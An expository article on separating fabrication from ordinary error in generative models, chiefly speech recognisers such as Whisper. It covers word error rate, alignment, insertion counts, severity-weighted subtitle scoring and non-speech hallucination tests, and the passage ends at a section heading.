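# Measuring fabrication separately from ordinary error in generative models

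## What counts as fabrication and what counts as ordinary error

Software that transcribes speech, describes pictures, summarises documents or answers questions makes an ordinary error when it misreads the evidence it has. A speech recogniser, for example, may mistake one word for a similar one or drop a phrase. The software fabricates when it produces content for which it had no evidence. Researchers usually call fabrication "hallucination", though the word's meaning varies between papers. Most accuracy figures combine fabrication and ordinary error into one number.

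Suppose a doctor says "take ten milligrams" and a speech recogniser writes it down. Here are four possible transcripts:

- "Take ten milligrams" is correct.
- "Take tin milligrams" contains a misheard word.
- "Take" leaves out the dose, which makes it an omission.
- "Take ten milligrams twice a day with food" gets every spoken word right and then adds an instruction that nobody gave. The addition is a fabrication.

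The invented instruction is the hardest of these errors for a reader to notice. Anyone who knows English can tell that "tin milligrams" should be "ten milligrams". A sentence that ends at "take" is clearly incomplete, so the reader knows to ask what is missing. But "twice a day with food" is a normal instruction for a medicine, and a reader would need the recording to find out that the doctor never said it. Frieske and Shi (2024) point out in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* that people who read a transcript of a lecture or speech may not be listening to the audio.

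Real transcripts can contain both ordinary errors and fabrications. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, ran recorded interviews through Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. One speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper produced "Take the bread and add butter", and then "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter". It misheard "pick" as "take", but nothing in the audio corresponds to the mixing bowl. Koenecke and colleagues add that a reader will work out that "orchestra violence" means "orchestra violins", whereas an invented quotation can permanently change the reader's impression of the speaker.

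Limited experimental evidence suggests that fluent text makes people less wary of errors. In a pilot survey reported in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) showed 89 people a series of machine translations, one of which was clumsy for some participants and fluent but wrong for others. Readers reacted strongly to the clumsy translation and much less to the fluent but wrong one, even though the survey also showed them a human translation. Each group had about thirty people and saw a single bad example, so the result is only suggestive. Readers who know the case do better. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft deleted the invented details, and the least experienced one left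 them in.

The same audit found six omissions, which complicate the ranking. A missing dose is obvious in a three-word transcript, but a line missing from a page of notes leaves no visible gap. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, warns that both omissions and hallucinations can be serious enough to change a patient's treatment.

### Support

Telling fabrication from ordinary error requires a definition of support. Evidence supports a claim in the output if anyone who accepts the evidence must also accept the claim, and contradicts the claim if they must reject it. Often the evidence does neither, and then it does not address the claim. The doctor's sentence supports "ten milligrams", contradicts "five milligrams" and does not address food.

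*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses logical notation to define three ways a source document D can relate to an output sentence s. D supports s when it logically implies s (D ⊨ s), contradicts s when it logically implies that s is false (D ⊨ ¬s), and does not address s when it implies neither.

Fabrication is output content that nothing in the input or other permitted evidence supports, even if it is true. An ordinary error is a mistake traceable to that evidence. The recording contradicts "tin", but the word is an ordinary error because it is one vowel away from what the doctor said. The food is a fabrication because nothing in the recording accounts for it. An omission is not a fabrication, since it adds no content that would need support.

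People can apply this test to speech fairly consistently. In *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński et al., 2026), ten paid annotators listened to recorded earnings calls and marked any stretch of transcript with "no phonetic correspondence" to the audio. Before an arbitrator stepped in, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

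### Intrinsic, extrinsic and true

An older distinction, still common, comes from research on summarising. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) called a hallucination *intrinsic* when the summary misuses material from the document, and *extrinsic* when it adds material that is not there. Their example is an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary mentioned "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is an intrinsic error because Khan and the mayoralty both appear in the article but the claim that he is a former mayor does not. Another system called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic because there is no Nigel in the article.

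In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave the definitions that most later work repeats. Intrinsic output contradicts the source, and extrinsic output cannot be verified from it. If the source says an Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019 and the summary says 2021, the error is intrinsic. If the summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine and the source does not mention China, the error is extrinsic. This usage differs slightly from that of Maynez and colleagues (2020), who class the description of Khan as a former mayor as intrinsic. They object only that the article does not confirm the description, which would arguably make the error extrinsic under the survey's definition.

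Both labels describe how the output relates to the source. Whether the output is true of the world is a separate question, and the answers combine freely:

| | The recording supports it | The recording does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | "Take ten milligrams": the doctor said so, and ten is the right dose | "Twice a day with food": nobody said so, but the prescription happens to agree |
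| **Incorrect** | "Take ten milligrams": the doctor said so, but meant to say five | "Twice a day with food": nobody said so, and the drug is for once a day on an empty stomach |

"Tin milligrams" also belongs in the bottom-right cell, since it is wrong and the recording does not support it. That cell therefore contains both misreadings and inventions, and separating them requires checking whether the mistake can be traced to the evidence.

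Accuracy scores cannot identify answers in the top right cell, where the content is correct but not based on the evidence. When answers are graded against a key, a lucky or remembered answer scores the same as one drawn from the evidence. A model can even be marked correct on a question about an image it never received. This failure is called a mirage when the model describes the missing image without expressing doubt. Transcription is a partial exception because the reference contains only the spoken words. Word error rate (the standard accuracy measure for transcripts) would count an unspoken "twice a day with food" as five extra words, but would not distinguish them from any other five errors.

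Summaries can contain unsupported content that is true. One system that Maynez and colleagues tested correctly dated the London election to 2016, a year the article never mentions. Across 500 BBC articles, their annotators found unsupported content in 73.1% of the best model's summaries, and 7.8% of its summaries were unsupported but true. The journalists' own one-sentence summaries contained unsupported content in 76.9% of cases, which the researchers presumed to be true and did not check. Unsupported content from these 2020 models was therefore mostly false, and measuring accuracy would have caught most of it. A model that has learned more facts will presumably guess right more often, so measuring accuracy will miss more of its fabrication.

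Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), who introduced the *HalluLens* benchmark for language models, argue that researchers should keep hallucination separate from factuality. Factuality is correctness about the world, and measuring it requires an outside authority that people may dispute and that has to change as the world does. They define hallucination as inconsistency with the model's input or training data. A model that repeats a falsehood from its training data is therefore wrong without hallucinating, and output that contradicts the user's input can be a hallucination even if it is true. They add that anyone trying to fix a model needs to know which problem it has, because training it to decline when unsure reduces hallucination without adding knowledge, while giving it retrieved documents does add knowledge.

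The separation seems right, but it is hard to apply because it depends on training data that outsiders can rarely inspect. Bang and colleagues address this by drawing their questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models trained on it. Their scheme also redefines "extrinsic" to mean inconsistent with the training data, so two papers that report an extrinsic hallucination rate may have measured different things. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), which adopts their distinction, makes the general point that a benchmark's starting definition shapes what it measures.

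Other researchers make truth the central test. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, count an output as hallucinated only if at least one of its claims is false according to a chosen reference. In one of their examples, a model gives the population of Freedonia, a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film, as two million. The retrieved document gives no population, so they mark the claim "unknown" and leave it out of the count. This rule is sensible for measuring falsehood, but it discards the most informative cases for judging whether a model relied on its evidence, including clear fabrications such as a population figure for a fictional country.

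### What counts as evidence

Liu and colleagues are more persuasive when they insist that every test should specify the reference its outputs are checked against. That reference is the document for a summariser, the audio for a speech recogniser, the image for a captioning model, and whatever it learned in training for a chatbot answering from memory. The same sentence can be legitimate in one of these settings and a fabrication in another. In their example, a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would mark this as a hallucination, but a researcher who tests general knowledge would mark it as correct. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) has a starker example, in which the supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998,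 which is true but contradicts the text.

Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe a system that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. When the doctor says "diuretic", the note can read "furosemide, 20 mg once daily". If the system had only the audio, the drug name and dose would be fabrications, however likely they were. But the system the two cardiologists use also has access to the patient's chart, which records that prescription, so those details are fully supported.

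Ji and colleagues observe that researchers tolerate very little unsupported content in summaries but more in open-ended conversation, where replies also have to be engaging. This tolerance is a judgement about how much fabrication matters in each task, and it should not change how many fabrications are counted.

### Hard cases

Some output goes beyond the evidence in ways most readers would accept. Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, give a chat in which Greg calls Betsy "honey" and asks her to pick up Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary called Johnny "their son", which is probably true, but nothing in the chat confirms it. Such inferences made up about 38% of the errors in summaries by the two large language models they studied, against 1% for BART, an older and smaller model. They consider many of these inferences reasonable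 in casual conversation, but warn that inferring diabetes from talk of blood sugar is far more consequential than inferring a family tie. An inference is less disputable when the text strongly implies it. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) labels implied conclusions as valid. For example, if Ashley feels guilty about accepting a date with a man her friend Lisa used to see, we can infer that Ashley knows Lisa might mind.

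Outside knowledge blurs the line further. In an example from Ding and colleagues, an article says the golfer Jack Nicklaus wore a green jacket, and the summary says he won the Masters. The claim looks unsupported unless the reader knows that Masters winners receive a green jacket. Ding and colleagues label a sentence "Out-Dependent" when the document implies it only in combination with world knowledge. About 9% of sentences fell into this category, averaged over the models they tested, while about 6% of GPT-5's sentences were plainly unfaithful. The two figures have different bases, but they suggest that a summariser's fabrication rate could easily double depending on whether a benchmark counts Out-Dependent sentences as fabrication. It is safer to report these sentences separately than to force them into either category.

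Contradictions are hard to classify for a different reason, because it may be impossible to tell from the output alone whether the model misread or invented. The Ebola summary with 2021 in place of 2019 could be either. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) lists a recording in which a speaker says "probably i i had asthma" and the transcript reads "What about Erasmus?" Human annotators called it a hallucination, but "Erasmus" sounds a good deal like "asthma", and the phonetic test in HALAS might well have disagreed with them about at least that word. The Dutch version of Meijer and de Jong's system transcribed the heart drug nebivolol as "patient rapporteert geen lol", or "patient reports no fun". The final "lol" came from the audio and the system made up the rest of the sentence to fit it, so the line is part mishearing and part invention.

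A speech recogniser can also loop, repeating a word or phrase over and over. Frieske and Shi classify loops as "oscillation", separate from hallucination, and so do Atwany and colleagues. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) counts a sustained loop without support in the audio as hallucination. It also counts a transcript that loses most of the speech, which is odd because lost speech adds no content. The HALAS annotators tagged a loop "Looping" if the speaker had said the repeated phrase and "Looping Hallucination" if not. That division seems the most useful, since repeating real speech can leave the meaning intact.

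Counting repetition loops as fabrication can greatly change how models compare. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports a test that masked 30% of the audio and counted insertions, which are output words that match nothing in the reference transcript. Whisper-small produced 51,797 insertions and Qwen3-1.7B produced 1,353, a ratio of 38 to 1. Loops made up 86% of Whisper-small's insertions and 3% of Qwen's. Without loops, the ratio falls to between five and six to one.

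## Word error rate and the counting of inserted words

Speech researchers have counted inserted words since the 1980s, as one of the three kinds of error that make up word error rate (WER). The formula is

WER = (S + I + D) / N

where N is the number of words in the reference, the human-made transcript that researchers treat as correct. S is the number of substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), D is the number of deletions (reference words with no counterpart in the output) and I is the number of insertions (output words with no counterpart in the reference).

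The doctor's sentence, "take ten milligrams", has N = 3. The transcript "take tin milligrams" contains one substitution, so its WER is 1/3, or 33%. "Take" has two deletions, so its WER is 2/3, or 67%. "Take ten milligrams twice a day with food" has five insertions, so its WER is 5/3, or 167%. The rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser can substitute or delete at most the N words the speaker said, but it can insert any number.

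### Alignment

Before it can count errors, scoring software has to decide which output word belongs with which reference word. It works through both texts from left to right. At each step it can pair the next two words, skip a reference word (a deletion) or skip an output word (an insertion). Each step has a cost, and the software looks for the cheapest route to the end. If d(i, j) is the lowest cost of aligning the first i reference words with the first j output words, then d(i, j) is the smallest of these sums:

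- d(i − 1, j − 1) plus the cost of pairing the two words, which is zero if they match
- d(i − 1, j) plus the cost of a deletion
- d(i, j − 1) plus the cost of an insertion

The software fills in a table of these values, traces the lowest-weight path back from the last cell, and counts the substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) along it.

In sclite, the scoring program from NIST, the US standards institute, an insertion or a deletion has a weight of 3 and a substitution has a weight of 4. The weights only select the alignment, and every error then counts as one in the WER. *Better Alignment Procedures for Speech Recognition Evaluation*, by Fisher and Fiscus, explains that NIST wanted the program to choose one substitution (4) over the equivalent deletion plus insertion (6). This suits misheard words, but it also means that the program will usually label an invented word as a substitution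 if there is an unmatched reference word nearby.

Several alignments can tie for the lowest total error weight. *A Text-to-Text Alignment Algorithm for Better Evaluation of Modern Speech Recognition Systems* (Borgholt, Havtorn and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the reference is "some things are worth noting" and the output is "something worth nothing period". If every error has the same weight, eleven alignments tie at five errors. Five of them have four substitutions, one deletion and no insertions. The other six match "worth" with "worth" and need an insertion after it. The WER is 100% in all eleven, but the insertion rate (I / N) is either 0% or 20%, depending on which alignment the software returns. NIST's weights would favour the alignments with an insertion here, which total 17 against 19 for the others.

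### From false alarms to insertions

"Insertion" replaced the older term "false alarm", which engineers used when early isolated-word recognisers output a word that nobody had spoken. In continuous speech the output words are not synchronised with the sound, so scorers can no longer identify false alarms with certainty, according to *Recognition score* (1997), part of a handbook from the European standards group EAGLES. They instead count insertions, the output words that the alignment leaves unpaired. An insertion is defined by comparing two texts, whereas a false alarm, which comes close to what fabrication means, is defined by what was said in the recording.

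When DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested speech recognisers in March 1987, each laboratory could use its own scoring software. Pallett, in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, called separate percentages for insertions, deletions and substitutions "valuable, but not required". By June 1988, the rules Pallett set out in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures for the June 1988 DARPA Benchmark Tests* required laboratories to report these percentages and use a standard scoring program.

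Leaving insertions out of the score can make a recogniser look far better than it is. HTK's *Evaluating Recognition Results*, a chapter in the manual of a toolkit for building recognisers, gives two similar-sounding figures. "Percent correct" is (N − S − D) / N, which ignores insertions. "Accuracy" is (N − S − D − I) / N, which equals 1 minus WER. In *HMM Model HTK TOOL KIT*, a help forum post, yogi (2019) asked why a home-trained recogniser had 39.6% of its words correct but an accuracy of −603%. The reference had 427 words and the recogniser had inserted 2,744, so the WER was 703%.

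Engineers can also partly control how many insertions a recogniser makes. Recognisers of the HTK generation scored each candidate transcript on how well it fitted the sound and how likely its word sequence was, and the user could add a fixed amount to the score for every word. A negative amount discourages extra words and a positive one encourages them. HTK's *Recognition using Test Databases* demonstrates this with an extreme setting of +100, which makes a digit recogniser that had output "one nine four" insert nine extra "oh"s among those digits, "oh" being the shortest word in its vocabulary. Newer software has similar settings, such as the output-length term in the scoring formula in NVIDIA's *ASR Language Modeling and Customization*.

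Reducing insertions tends to increase deletions. Daniel Povey, the lead developer of the Kaldi speech toolkit, advised one user to aim for a third to a half as many insertions as deletions. The user asked whether the ratio had any theory behind it or was "just a trick of the art" (Katsnelson, 2015, *LM weight*). A low insertion rate may therefore reflect only an adjusted setting, and it means little without the deletion rate.

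### Three transcripts with the same score

Suppose three recognisers transcribe the same 100-word passage. System A misrecognises ten scattered words. System B gets every word right and then adds a ten-word sentence that nobody spoke. System C gets 90 words right but replaces a ten-word sentence with an unrelated one of the same length.

| System | S | D | I | WER | Insertion rate | Words invented |
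|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 0% | 10 |

The insertion rate separates B from A, but it is zero for C, which invented as many words as B. Under NIST's alignment penalties, pairing C's invented sentence with the real one adds up to 40, while deleting the real sentence and inserting the invented one adds up to 60, so the software counts ten substitutions. A and C then have identical counts, and any formula built from S, D and I gives them the same score. Unrelated English sentences often share a "the" or an "of", and if one falls in the same position in both, C's WER drops to 9%, below A's.

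When invented speech replaces real speech, the insertion count mostly reflects the difference in length, because insertions minus deletions always equals the number of output words minus the number of reference words. In an example from Frieske and Shi, the reference is the twelve-word sentence "captain lake did not look at all like a london dandy now". The output is 34 words of dialogue about an Annabel and an Aunt Rachel, with no word in common. The alignment with the fewest errors has 12 substitutions and 22 insertions, so about a third of the invented words count as substitutions rather than insertions.

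Insertions can also appear where the recogniser has fabricated nothing, so an insertion is neither necessary nor sufficient for fabrication. If the speaker says "isn't" and the recogniser writes "is not", the difference counts as a substitution and an insertion under the 1988 DARPA rules described by Pallett. NIST later let transcribers list acceptable alternatives, such as "what are" and "what're", which removes some of these cases.

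Speech researchers knew about part of this problem early on. Melvyn Hunt, a researcher in Ottawa, simulated eight-word sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary with known error rates and checked how well alignment recovered those rates. Pallett reports that the estimate was close for a good recogniser, at 2.46% insertions against a true 2.54%. For a very bad one, with true rates of 100% insertions and 26.9% deletions, alignment gave 73.2% and 0.16%, because it had paired nearly all the deletions with insertions and counted each pair as a substitution. *Figures of merit for assessing connected-word recognisers* (Hunt, 1990) confirmed the direction of the bias on real DARPA test data. Percent correct was less biased, but it ignores insertions. Insertion counts are therefore least reliable when recognition is poor. This is a problem for measuring invention, because noisy or unclear speech often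 triggers it.

Better alignment helps somewhat. Fisher and Fiscus aligned words by their sounds and showed 13 speech experts the results beside the standard alignments, without saying which was which. The experts preferred alignment by sound in 292 of 325 comparisons. Borgholt and colleagues align by individual characters and penalise pairs of dissimilar words, so their software would probably split C's sentence into deletions and insertions, and the invention would then raise the insertion rate. But it could split a badly misheard word in the same way, because it compares two texts without access to the recording. Sclite can also align words by when they occur. The DARPA organisers considered using word times in 1988 but decided that marking every word boundary by hand would not be worthwhile.

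### Dilution and silence

Invented words can be hard to detect in the WER for a large test set, even when the software counts them all correctly. Suppose the test set has 1,000 utterances of ten words each, so that N = 10,000. If a recogniser adds five invented words to 1% of the utterances, the 50 insertions raise its WER by 50/10,000, or 0.5 percentage points, for example from 5% to 5.5%. A reader could not tell from that increase alone whether the recogniser made up a phrase in one utterance in a hundred or misheard 50 more small words.

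The 1% is realistic. *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models* (Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) cites about that rate for Whisper from the study by Koenecke and colleagues. Half a point is also small compared with the errors that human transcribers make. NIST's *ASR Metrics* gives a WER of 10.3% for the human-made closed captions in one collection of broadcasts. If researchers used captions like those as the reference, errors in the captions could easily obscure the effect of the invented phrases.

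WER is undefined for a recording in which nobody speaks, because N = 0 and the formula divides by N. Pooling the silent recording with others avoids the division by zero, but five words invented during a silent minute would then add only 0.05 percentage points to the WER of a 10,000-word test. The EAGLES handbook has a better method, left over from isolated-word recognition, which divides the number of false alarms by the length of the recording. The same five words would then give a rate of five per minute, or 0.083 per second. Silence also removes the difficulty with substitutions, since there are no reference words to pair with the output, and so every word the recogniser produces is both an insertion and a fabrication.

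### Weighting errors by severity

WER gives every error the same weight. In an example from Koudounas and colleagues, "take the medication" becomes "skip the medication", which is a single substitution, just like "tin" for "ten". For live subtitles, many researchers use a measure that takes account of such differences, the NER model, which Romero-Fresco and Martínez published in 2015. Its formula is

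Accuracy = (N − E − R) / N × 100

where N is the number of words in the subtitles. R is the total penalty for recognition errors, and E is the total for "edition" errors, which arise when a subtitler cuts or rephrases what the speaker said and loses information. Harmless rephrasing costs nothing.

According to GALMA, a media accessibility research group in Galicia, a human assessor grades each error as minor, standard or serious, with penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Romero-Fresco and Fresno, in *The accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English*, define the grades by their effect on the viewer. A minor error does not affect comprehension, a standard error causes confusion or omits something the viewer needs, and a serious error introduces a "new, credible, and incorrect meaning". Subtitles need a score of at least 98% to be acceptable.

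On this scale, "tin milligrams" would presumably be a minor error and the missing dose a standard one. "Skip the medication" would be serious, and so would "twice a day with food" if the drug should be taken once a day on an empty stomach.

Grading by severity can change which system looks better. Romero-Fresco and Fresno compared automatic captions from Microsoft and Google on 58 minutes of British television in 2018. Microsoft had the higher average accuracy, 96% against 95.5%, and made about 21 errors a minute to Google's 28. But 2% of Microsoft's errors were serious, compared with 1% of Google's, or roughly 0.4 serious errors a minute for Microsoft and 0.3 for Google. The percentages are rounded, so the gap could be smaller or larger.

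In their 2020 study of American captions, automatic captions contained 1,295 errors and stenographers' captions contained 307 over the same three clips. About 1% of the automatic errors and 4% of the stenographers' errors were serious, or roughly a dozen in each set. These percentages are also rounded, so the automatic captions could have had anywhere from about 6 to 19 serious errors. Still, the automatic captions' much lower accuracy (96.3% against 99.1%) came mainly from errors that were not serious.

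The overall NER score can still hide serious errors. A score of 98% on 1,000 words of subtitles means 20 penalty points, which could come from eighty minor errors or from twenty serious ones, each a plausible falsehood. The number of serious errors is therefore more informative than the score for measuring invented content.

Even that number does not measure fabrication, because severity depends on how an error affects the meaning, not on where it came from. "Skip" for "take" could be a mishearing, and a harmless invented phrase might count as minor. Grading also takes a lot of human time. At a conference on live subtitling, Romero-Fresco and Fresno (2023) reported a 40% success rate for automated NER scoring, which handled minor errors well but sometimes confused standard errors, where meaning is lost, with serious ones, where it changes.

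### Models trained on the wrong transcripts

Frieske and Shi studied the problem in 2024 with an experiment designed to produce invented speech. They defined hallucinations as fluent transcripts unrelated in meaning to the audio. To their knowledge, nobody had studied such errors in speech recognition before. Earlier speech papers had used "hallucinate" to mean generating artificial recognition errors.

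Frieske and Shi adapted two methods from machine translation to speech. Lee and colleagues (2018) found that inserting a word at the beginning of a source sentence was the most effective way to make a translation system hallucinate, and that BLEU, the usual translation score, did not reveal the problem. Frieske and Shi used noise instead of an inserted word. The second method came from Raunak and colleagues (2021), who trained translation systems on deliberately mismatched sentence pairs to see what kinds of error followed.

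They trained five copies of one model on 360 hours of audiobook recordings. The baseline had only the original data. For each of the other four, they added 10,000 recordings with the wrong transcripts, equal to about 8% of the original training data. The mismatches followed different patterns:

| Model | Added training data | WER on clean test speech | Average WER over four evaluation sets |
|---|---|---|---|
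| Baseline | None | 7.27% | 11.38% |
| Repeat-unique | Repeated recordings, each time with a different wrong transcript | 6.99% | 12.20% |
| Unique-unique | Different recordings, each with its own wrong transcript | 8.47% | 13.88% |
| Repeat-repeat | Ten wrong pairs, repeated many times | 10.71% | 15.41% |
| Unique-repeat | Different recordings with repeated wrong transcripts | 16.78% | 27.41% |

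On clean speech, the repeat-unique model scored slightly better than the baseline despite its bad training data. The unique-unique model was only 1.2 points worse, yet it was the one whose hallucinations increased when Frieske and Shi disturbed the audio. The repeat-repeat model had a higher WER than the unique-unique model, but it usually failed by looping. Anyone choosing between these last two models by WER would have picked the unique-unique model, even though it was more prone to fabrication.

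Frieske and Shi conclude that WER cannot distinguish hallucinatory models from others. That is a little strong, since the unique-unique model had a higher WER than the baseline on all four evaluation sets. WER showed that the model was worse, but not that fabrication was part of the reason.

To expose the difference, they devised a test that needs no access to the training data. The model first transcribes each recording as it is. If the WER is below 30, the testers add a burst of random noise to the start of the recording and run the model again. In either run, a transcript with a WER above 30 counts as a hallucination if it also passes two checks:

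- Its cosine similarity to the reference is below 0.2. Cosine similarity compares two texts as lists of numbers representing their meaning, and a value near zero indicates that they are unrelated.
- Its perplexity is below 200. Perplexity is (1/P)^(1/n), where P is the probability that a language model assigns to the sentence and n is its number of words. Low perplexity indicates fluent text, so this check excludes gibberish.

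The testers then compared the number of hallucinations with and without the noise. The baseline model produced similar numbers in both cases, but the unique-unique model produced more with noise. One second of noise at the start was the most effective way to cause hallucinations, while noise throughout the recording mostly caused ordinary recognition errors. The unique-unique model's hallucinations were mostly new text, whereas the unique-repeat model usually output the wrong transcripts that had been repeated in its training data.

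The experiment has some weaknesses. With 8% mismatched data, hallucinations made up only 1–2% of the evaluation data for most models, so Frieske and Shi doubled the mismatched share to 16% to get clear patterns. The clearest evidence of hallucination therefore comes from different models than the WERs in the table, which are for the 8% models. They also set the thresholds by looking at their own results. The noise that worked on studio-quality audiobooks was too weak for Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings that are already noisy.

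The thresholds also limit what the test can find. The test would flag none of systems A, B and C if applied to the whole 100-word passage, since each has a WER of 10. It would probably catch C if applied sentence by sentence, because C's invented sentence is unrelated to the real one. But it would probably miss an invented phrase attached to a correct sentence, as in "take ten milligrams twice a day with food", because the correct words keep the similarity high. Later work, including HALAS and a measure called the hallucination error rate, labels invented speech more directly.

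Another approach keeps the word counts but changes their weights. Koudounas and colleagues include a "lexical fabrication" score in their benchmark, SHALLOW, equal to 0.5 times the share of inserted words, plus 0.3 times the share of substituted words, plus 0.2 times the share of deleted words. They weight insertions most heavily because inserted words usually have the least basis in the audio.

In SHALLOW's own examples, the lexical fabrication score ranks errors much as WER does. When "They are playing chess outside" gains the invented words "with magical stones", the WER is 60% and the lexical fabrication score is 0.19. When "They joined us for dinner" becomes "They came over to eat with us", which means much the same, the WER is 120% and the lexical fabrication score is 0.38. The harmless paraphrase scores twice as high as the invention on both measures. SHALLOW's separate score for errors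 of meaning gives a more sensible order, with 0.29 for the invention and 0.17 for the paraphrase.

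## Direct measures of invented speech

The simplest way to test whether a speech recogniser invents words is to give it a recording in which nobody speaks, since any words it produces are then fabricated. When the recording contains speech, researchers have to distinguish invented words from misheard ones. Some do this by listening to the recordings, and others use a language model.

### Recordings without speech

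For *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 audio files without speech. Most of the files came from AudioSet, a large collection of YouTube clips. The rest came from smaller sound collections or were silence or artificial noise. The researchers removed every file whose tags suggested speech, voices or singing, and they removed all music because the tags did not reliably separate songs from instrumental pieces. Whisper produced words or numbers for 121,378 of the files, or 40.3%. This figure includes loops, which appeared in about 9% of the invented transcripts.

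Whisper often invented the same phrases. "Thank you" made up a quarter of the invented transcripts and "thanks for watching" another tenth. Less common ones included "subtitles by the amara org community", which suggests that Whisper learned them from video subtitles in its training data. About a third of the invented transcripts appeared only once.

How often Whisper invented text varied widely with clip length. When Barański and colleagues cut or joined 200 of the files to fixed lengths, Whisper produced text for 52% of the one-second clips, 12% of the ten-second clips and 62% of the thirty-second clips. Fewer than a third of these inventions matched the text Whisper had produced for the original file, so the sound alone does not determine the invented text.

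They turned the recurring phrases into a filter called the "bag of hallucinations". It includes phrases that occurred more than four times and that a separate language model rates as unlikely in ordinary English (a log probability below −10). "Thanks for watching" is included, with a score of −13.3. The filter doesn't remove Whisper's most common invention, "Thank you", which scores −9.2 because people say it so often. The software removes loops from a transcript, then deletes any phrase in the bag.

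To test the filter, the researchers added noises before and after clips of real speech, which raised Whisper's WER to 104.8%. The filter lowered it to 17.1%. A good voice activity detector, which removes the stretches without speech before transcription, lowered it to 8.0%, and the two together lowered it to 6.5%. The filter also reduced "detected hallucinations" to zero, but that result means little because the test detected only loops and phrases in the bag, which the filter is designed to delete.

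The rate also depends on what counts as text. *AURA* (Shankar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports two rates for Whisper large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a collection of city sounds such as sirens and drilling. The raw rate, which counts any output, even a lone full stop, was 98.00%. The normalised rate, which counts only what remains after software strips punctuation, was 89.18%. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) found a wider gap on 42 clips of room tone, where the same model produced some output for every clip but words for only 61.9% of them. The normalised rate is the better measure of fabrication, since a stray full stop adds nothing false to the transcript.

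Even if we count only words, the same model has rates of 40%, 62% and 89% in three studies. Clip length may explain part of the difference, since AudioSet clips last ten seconds and UrbanSound8K clips average under four. Barański and colleagues also set Whisper to English, while Zolkepli let it detect the language. Two non-speech rates are comparable only if the clips, settings and scoring rule were the same.

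### Why silence on noise is not enough

A recogniser that never outputs anything would get a perfect score on a non-speech test. Training can push a real model in that direction. The AURA method leaves Whisper's original weights alone and learns small adjustments to the part of the model that links each output word to the sound. The training data are non-speech clips with empty transcripts, and a gate applies the adjustments mainly where the link to the sound looks unreliable. Shankar and colleagues compared AURA with JoLA, an existing method, which they ran with the same adjustments but no such gate:

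| Method | Passes through the training data | Normalised rate on non-speech | WER on clean speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Whisper large-v3 | – | 89.18% | 1.91% |
| AURA | 15 | 1.94% | 2.29% |
| AURA | 25 | 0.93% | 4.40% |
| JoLA | 25 | 0.97% | 15.21% |

After 15 passes, AURA's raw rate was 1.97%, so almost no stray punctuation remained either. After 25 passes, JoLA's word error rate (WER) on clean speech was eight times that of the original model, but on the non-speech test alone it looks twice as good as AURA after 15.

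Zolkepli found the same trade-off in models already in use. Of five versions of Whisper, the one that produced text least often was a version that a Malaysian group had fine-tuned, partly on non-speech audio. It produced words for 16.7% of the room-tone clips and 9.3% of a larger set of non-speech sounds, compared with 61.9% and 89.9% for Whisper large-v3. However, it output nothing for 58% of clips in which someone repeated a word or phrase, and it recovered only 41.1% of the spoken test phrases, compared with 69.8% for the baseline model. Zolkepli suggests that the model learned to avoid producing text rather than to recognise silence.

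To fix this, he added synthetic recordings in which a voice really says the stock phrases, so that the model had to learn when "thank you for watching" is correct. The best resulting model produced words for 2.4% of the room-tone clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. But on real-world audio without voices, it produced words 47.8% of the time, down from 99.9%.

Non-speech tests also miss invention in recordings that contain speech. Barański and colleagues took 80 clips that Whisper transcribed correctly and added other sounds around the speech. One second of added sound caused detectable hallucination in 0.3% of cases, and thirty seconds caused it in 44.5%, mostly as loops. Long stretches of other sound around speech can therefore trigger invention even when Whisper can transcribe the words correctly. These tests still provide little evidence about errors such as a recogniser adding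 an instruction to the end of a doctor's sentence.

Ordinary test sets can also hide the difference between invented speech and ordinary transcription errors. Shankar and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on TED talks, and its word error rate (WER) fell from 12.4% to 8.2%. About a fifth of the test segments had empty reference transcripts. On the segments with speech, the WER fell only from 3.8% to 3.4%, so most of the improvement came from learning to output nothing between sentences.

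### Listening to real recordings

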